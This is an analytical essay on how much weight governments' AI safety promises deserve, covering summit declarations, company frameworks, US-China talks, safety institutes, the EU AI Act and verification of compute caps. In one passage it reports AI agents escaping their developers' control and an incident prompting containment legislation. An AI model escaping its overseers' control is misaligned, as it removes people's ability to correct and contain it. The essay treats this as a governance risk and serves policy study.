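About 60 countries, including China, France, Germany and India, signed the statement at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. A British spokesman said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. That is a reasonable complaint about a vague document, but a year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which was no more demanding. More than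 80 countries and organizations, including China, supported that declaration, which treats security largely as a matter for voluntary measures led by industry.

China endorsed the general texts of 2023, 2025 and 2026 but not the more specific ones from Seoul. It followed a similar pattern at the REAIM summits on military AI.

### Company promises at government summits

On the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

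This was more definite than anything governments had promised about their own conduct. But no government promised to check the frameworks or to act if a company broke its commitments. The next day, ministers promised to develop their own thresholds with the same companies. The hosts had arranged the two sets of pledges as a joint effort, and Dawn's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at summit* presented them that way. The practice began at Bletchley, where governments and ten AI developers put their names to a single statement on *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023).

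The arrangement let governments take credit for restraint that only companies could exercise. It also meant that when the companies published their thresholds, there was no government standard to compare them with.

By March 2025, shortly after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded all 12 in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, far short of what experts would expect from, say, an airline. The study graded only the documents, so a company with careful engineers but a thin framework would score badly.

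In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined an earlier set of promises, the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading developers in 2023. They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences publicly.

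Governments would be harder to grade this way. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores each G7 member for full, partial or no compliance with its summit commitments, but a grader of the Bletchley Declaration would struggle to name anything a government could do that would count as failure.

### China's plans and rules

President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and the Chinese government followed it with an action plan in July 2025. The plan calls for risk assessment and testing, but neither document sets China a deadline or lets outsiders check what it does. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organization headquartered in Shanghai. A Chinese standards committee revised a technical framework in September 2025 that warns that AI could escape human control, but companies do not have to follow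 it.

China's binding rules are stronger than its plans suggest. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer generative AI to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register the model with the authorities. The Chinese state can therefore block a release, which neither the American nor the British government has the power to do. However, the assessments mostly cover political content and other illegal output, so a model could pass and still pose the risks that worried the governments at Bletchley. The assessments also don't cover models that a company trains only for internal use.

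### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risks, but the talks stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute this partly to who was in the delegations. They recommend that each side pair senior officials with technical experts and limit the agenda to shared technical problems, leaving out export controls.

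President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again at talks on AI between their governments. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan but gave no details of the talks' scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's ambassador in Washington spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety, according to *China, US launch AI dialogue*. The analyst Scott Singer told ThePrint that the Chinese side was also worried that the United States regulated its most advanced models too little.

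In Washington in September, the two leaders went further by establishing a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and agreeing on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. If a Chinese model helped criminals attack an American hospital, the United States might expect China to use the channel, but China might see no reason to.

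The two governments described the agreement in different terms. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to call the technology by that name, which is the one Trump prefers. The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue". The difference has no practical effect, but it shows that the White House's account of what both sides accepted needs checking against China's.

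Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, added that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Even so, a working channel would be useful in a crisis, and each side could verify that it had been set up. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, also reports that the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

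Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on basic safety rules, but no stronger source seems to confirm this. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to keep the technology under human control.

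Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he made a narrower claim, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Commanders order major operations anyway, so the narrower version rules out almost nothing. It would allow a drone to pick one truck and attack it, while the broader version might restrict such a drone, depending on what "involved" means. Neither government appears to have published a joint text that would show which version they accepted. American diplomats were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same week, so Washington evidently saw no conflict between that opposition and the agreement Bessent described.

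The United Nations has asked even less of governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military uses. The panel reports on evidence and cannot tell any state what to do. The United States still voted against its members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

### The safety institutes

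Britain and the United States acted on their statements at Bletchley by setting up AI safety institutes, which they announced around the time of the summit. The British institute grew out of a task force that had received £100 million earlier in 2023, and it hired researchers from leading AI companies to test models for dangerous abilities.

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on crime and national security, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or free speech. The narrower remit did not weaken its main work. The institute continued to test models and fund research on keeping AI systems under control, and by December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models and published a report on the trends it saw.

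The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. One director lost the job in April within days of being hired, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has filled in since.

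The center has also stopped publishing its findings on AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress results, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that could make the center more secure by writing it into law and authorizing its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

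### Access to models before release

The American center runs on $10 million a year, and its best result is the access it has gained to companies' models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements they had signed in 2024. The center had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

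Trump expanded this arrangement with an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release frontier models, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The government would get access to a model for up to 30 days. An early draft of the order would reportedly have made the review mandatory, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

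CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finished the framework in August but had not published it. Foreign governments therefore can't tell what the reviewers look for or what happens if a model fails. Later that month, after several reports of AI agents escaping their developers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

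The British institute also depends on companies' consent. It can advise a company to delay a release but can't order a delay, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to submit its next model. So far the largest American developers have kept cooperating. They benefit from free expert testing, and they might face compulsory testing if they stopped.

### Laws

In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden issued a binding order that required companies training the largest AI models to report their plans and safety test results to the US government. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months later, and no federal law has replaced it. As of August 2026, a House committee had yet to work through the text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to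 the bill after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

California has gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. This turns part of what companies promised in Seoul into law, although the state legislature that passed it had signed nothing there. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

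In its 2024 election campaign, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. By early 2026 its government had not introduced a bill.

The EU has made the firmest commitment of any signatory. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report major incidents. The law presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level all the leading models exceed. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

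The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it has had little chance to show how strict it will be. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a targeting system like those France and Germany may buy.

France and Germany tried to keep the duties for general-purpose models out of the law. In November 2023, about two weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, they joined Italy in proposing that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany both had promising AI start-ups that the duties might burden. The declaration recommends a "pro-innovation" approach and mentions codes of conduct, so the proposal did not contradict it, but the proposal shows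 how little they thought the declaration required. They eventually accepted the binding duties as part of a compromise.

The EU has since delayed another part of the Act. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. Companies had complained, correctly, that the technical standards they needed were not ready. Although the original dates were in a directly binding law with penalties, the EU moved the first less than a week before it fell due. The delay does not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which are closest to the summit promises.

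### Public money for faster development

No government promised at the summits to slow AI development, so spending to speed it up doesn't break a pledge. That spending is still a rough guide to governments' priorities, if we take into account that training a model costs far more than testing it.

In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. One contract at its full value would fund the American testing center for 20 years. The contracts pay for military applications, not for training new models, but they also give the developers revenue and an important customer.

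At the Paris summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train frontier models. Private companies are expected to supply much of the money. Britain set aside about £2 billion for its AI plan in June 2025, much of it for public computing that university researchers can also use. China launched a state-backed AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, in January 2025.

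India's budget allows the most direct comparison, because one program funds both AI development and safety. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024, has 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. About 44 per cent is for computing power and about 0.2 per cent is for "safe and trusted AI".

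## What the weapons talks imply for reading frontier AI promises

The record of the weapons talks is a reason to doubt what governments say about frontier AI, but how strong a reason depends on how alike the two subjects are. The argument for carrying the doubt over needs three premises:

1. In the weapons talks, governments described their policies in ways that left their own programs free.
2. Frontier AI offers governments military and economic gains at least as tempting as those from autonomous weapons.
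3. Nothing else about frontier AI makes promises on it harder to break or easier to check.

If all three are true, a promise about AI deserves about the same discount as a similarly worded promise about weapons.

The weapons record supports the claim about governments' policies only as it applies to their reassurances. Most statements about human control did not rule out any weapon the speaker's country already had, while the American and Russian refusals to negotiate a treaty were a good guide to what both countries did next. A reader who applied that lesson to AI would discount assurances and take refusals seriously. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) covers Trump's warning in Shenzhen against regulation. Other governments can probably learn more about American policy from that warning than from either leader's remarks about human control.

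The gains from frontier AI are, if anything, larger. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Apple have committed more than $650 billion to AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Next Web. That is about 12 times what the Pentagon requested for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, although most of the companies' money will serve commercial customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. That week, his government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

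The premise that the weapons talks and frontier AI are otherwise alike is the weakest of the three, because only some features of the talks recur with AI.

### Where the two subjects are alike

Definitions cause similar trouble. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On its own, that definition would have the same weakness as China's five criteria for autonomous weapons, because a government could build almost anything and say that it fell short. The draft therefore relies mainly on limits on computing, and presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond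 those limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Civilian and military uses of frontier AI also overlap, perhaps even more than they do for drones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI data centres, describes computing power as much more dual-use than the materials for nuclear weapons. The same chips can switch from running a customer service program to selecting military targets within a day, so counting chips would not show how they are being used.

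Unlike in the Geneva talks, no government can veto an AI summit declaration. One that dislikes the text can decline to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. But a declaration without the United States or China would leave out most frontier AI, so hosts who want both signatures have to soften the text, much as the chair in Geneva did.

### Danger to the country that builds it

An autonomous weapon mostly endangers the people it is sent to attack. An AI system that escaped human control could also devastate the country that built it, which gives that country a reason to be honest about the danger and to keep a promise to avoid it. Analysts made this point to ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but added that competition made substantial cooperation unlikely in the near future. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp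 and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a severe enough shared threat can lead rivals to cooperate fairly quickly.

The more likely leaders think a disaster is, the more the danger restrains their government. Suppose a government has promised to stop a risky project, and it values finishing the project in secret at 10 units and losing control of the AI at minus 100. It expects to gain from breaking the promise if doing so adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Leaders who put the added risk at 2 points would expect to gain 10 and lose 2, so they would continue. Leaders who put it at 20 points would stop. Both groups could sincerely say at a summit that they feared losing control of AI.

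Experts disagree about the likelihood, and leaders' private estimates are unknown. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt. A government may also expect its rival to carry on regardless, so that its own restraint would remove only part of the danger and lose it the race.

Armies don't want drones that attack their own troops, but that concern has led them to adopt internal rules far more readily than international ones. Governments that fear losing control of AI could likewise guard their own systems carefully while refusing to let anyone else inspect them. That fear also gives them little reason to keep promises about cyberattacks or surveillance, which mainly harm other people.

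### How much a satellite can see

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and large groups of chips need power and cooling that are hard to hide. Outsiders can therefore observe some AI projects much more easily than the software in a drone.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how this advantage shrinks with the size of the facility. They measure size in H100s, Nvidia chips used as a common unit. The table shows their estimates and the time each facility would need to reach two possible caps on training, 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ calculations. The times assume that the chips run continuously at half their peak speed of 990 trillion calculations a second.

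| H100s or equivalent | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a container | 8 months | 640 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A plant unusually large for the building | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | A plant on an industrial scale | 6 hours | 8 months |

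Satellites can reliably find facilities of about 10 megawatts or more if nobody is hiding them. One classifier found every site of that size in its sample but missed all four smaller sites. A country trying to break a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would need a facility several times larger than 10 megawatts. It could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month, in a building that looks like a hospital from above. Proposed caps cover this whole range, and the strictest are the hardest to monitor by satellite.

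Deliberate concealment makes a facility of any size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

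*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a large training run on the seabed is possible but would be slow and expensive, mainly because nobody could reach the equipment to repair it. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips on land, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Anyone trying to evade a treaty would do better to build underground or inside something that looks like a factory.

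Caps on computing also go out of date, so a promise to respect a fixed cap becomes easier to keep each year and protects less. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. After a little over four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ calculations would take 10²², the level at which their draft treaty only begins to require monitoring. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

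### What the chips are doing

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Here AI is again like the drone, because the difference is in the software.

Power use and network traffic provide clues to whether computers are training AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operators cooperated. Nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguise the work. Even 95 per cent accuracy would be awkward for a treaty. If an inspector checked 1,000 jobs, 10 of them forbidden, a classifier equally accurate on both kinds would catch nine or ten of the forbidden ones but also flag about 50 permitted ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. A newer paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*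 (2026), addresses disguised training directly. It uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia chip, including periods when training was hidden among declared work of another kind.

Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of verification, some nearly ready and others not. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use could provide stronger evidence, but a determined state could probably get around them until engineers solve several open problems.

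Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace verification tools that don't exist yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Much of this research comes from people who hope for an agreement, and governments have not visibly begun the effort this forecast depends on.

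Rules about what a model can do would be harder to check than rules about its size. A developer might show inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says simple methods of catching this should be available soon. It also says that today's chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state, and that AI abilities are advancing faster than the tests for them. The severe-risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul would have been hard to check for the same reasons.

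### When companies do the work

Governments in Geneva were mostly discussing weapons they would buy and use themselves, while at the AI summits they made promises about technology that private companies build. This makes some of the summit promises more believable, because a government can pass a law against something it has no plans to do itself, and because company employees can quit and speak publicly. According to ABC News, Anthropic and OpenAI also announced in September 2026 that they were slowing AI development, although no government had required it. Anthropic's chief executive warned at the same time that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

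But a government without such a law is promising something it can't deliver, and it can blame the companies afterwards. Its own orders may even conflict with the companies' promises. Under the American memorandum of June 2026, which Fudan University summarizes, a company that found a dangerous fault in a model the Pentagon was using might need the government's approval to withdraw it. That could conflict with the companies' promise in Seoul not to deploy models that are too risky.

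### Three promises compared

The four questions have very different answers for a summit declaration, a legal duty on developers and a cap on training. The cap is hypothetical and follows the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Question | Bletchley Declaration | EU duties for the largest models | Cap of 10²⁴ calculations with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it rule out? | Nothing definite | Supplying a model without testing it and reducing serious risks | Training any model above the cap |
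| Does that include anything the state has or is buying? | No | Leading commercial models, but not purely military AI | Successors to every leading model |
| What would breaking or reversing it cost? | Almost nothing | Fines or restrictions for a company; a public change of law for the EU | Sanctions, and possibly action to stop the project |
| Can outsiders check? | Only that meetings and reports happened | The European Commission can, other governments mostly can't | Yes at declared sites, less well at hidden ones |
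| Reading | Cheap talk | Costly for developers, less so for the EU | Costly signal once inspectors have access |

The EU's duties involve two promises, that companies will follow them and that the EU will enforce them. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. It might accept that fine to release a valuable model a few months early, so the Commission's power to restrict the model is probably the stronger deterrent. The EU's promise to enforce the duties is weaker, since it has already postponed other duties in the same law.

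The cap would require far more. Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about four years to reach the cap. A government would bear most of the burden when it moved its chips and admitted the inspectors, so its signature alone would be much weaker evidence than its first year of compliance.

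Even then, the chips would exist, and a government that expelled the inspectors could soon begin a forbidden training run, a risk that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an act that makes breaking a promise difficult or impossible. Destroying the chips would come closer to that than monitoring them, but it would end the useful work they do, and few governments would agree to it.

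### The same sentence with money, law and inspectors

Suppose a minister says at a summit, "No company in our country will train a more powerful model until independent experts have approved its plans." If the government does nothing more, the promise is not binding. Nobody has named the experts or defined "more powerful", and a company that ignores the minister faces no penalty.

If the government then gives an expert body enough money and staff to review every plan, it is easier to believe that the reviews will happen. They would still depend on companies' consent, as the work of the American and British testing institutes does. But if the same government pays for a computing centre to train such models and exempts it from review, the minister's sentence looks like a hedge at best.

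A law that defines the threshold and lets the body stop a training run would change the consequences of a breach. Legislation would be harder to undo than an executive order, which a new leader can revoke alone, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. But rivals abroad might still suspect that officials would enforce the law less strictly against a national champion, or that the army was training its own model.

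Foreign inspectors would address that suspicion, at least for the sites they could enter. But without the law's definitions, they would be of little use because they would have no agreed standard for judging the chips' activity. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI has none of these so far. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

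### Whether discounting discourages first steps

If listeners dismiss every promise that nobody can enforce, governments have less reason to make more of them and may stop. That matters because enforceable agreements often start with weaker ones. Even Scher and colleagues, who propose a full treaty, suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures because they see no political will for the treaty yet.

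This is a good objection to treating all unenforced promises as equal, but a weaker one to discounting them, because discounting a promise only means relying on it no more than the evidence allows. Giving vague promises full credit would also do harm, since a government that earns the same praise for "as appropriate act" as for a dated commitment will choose the vaguer wording. The weapons talks produced principles in 2019 but still no binding rule, which shows that a first step may not lead any further.

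A better test of an early promise is whether it makes a later one easier to check. Export controls are a possible place to start, because the United States already wants to know where its chips go. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that governments could use export controls to try out methods that broader agreements would need. China might not welcome a method first built to restrict it, so the two countries would probably have to redesign it together. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September would pass the test more easily, because it needs no inspectors and each side would know whether the other had answered.
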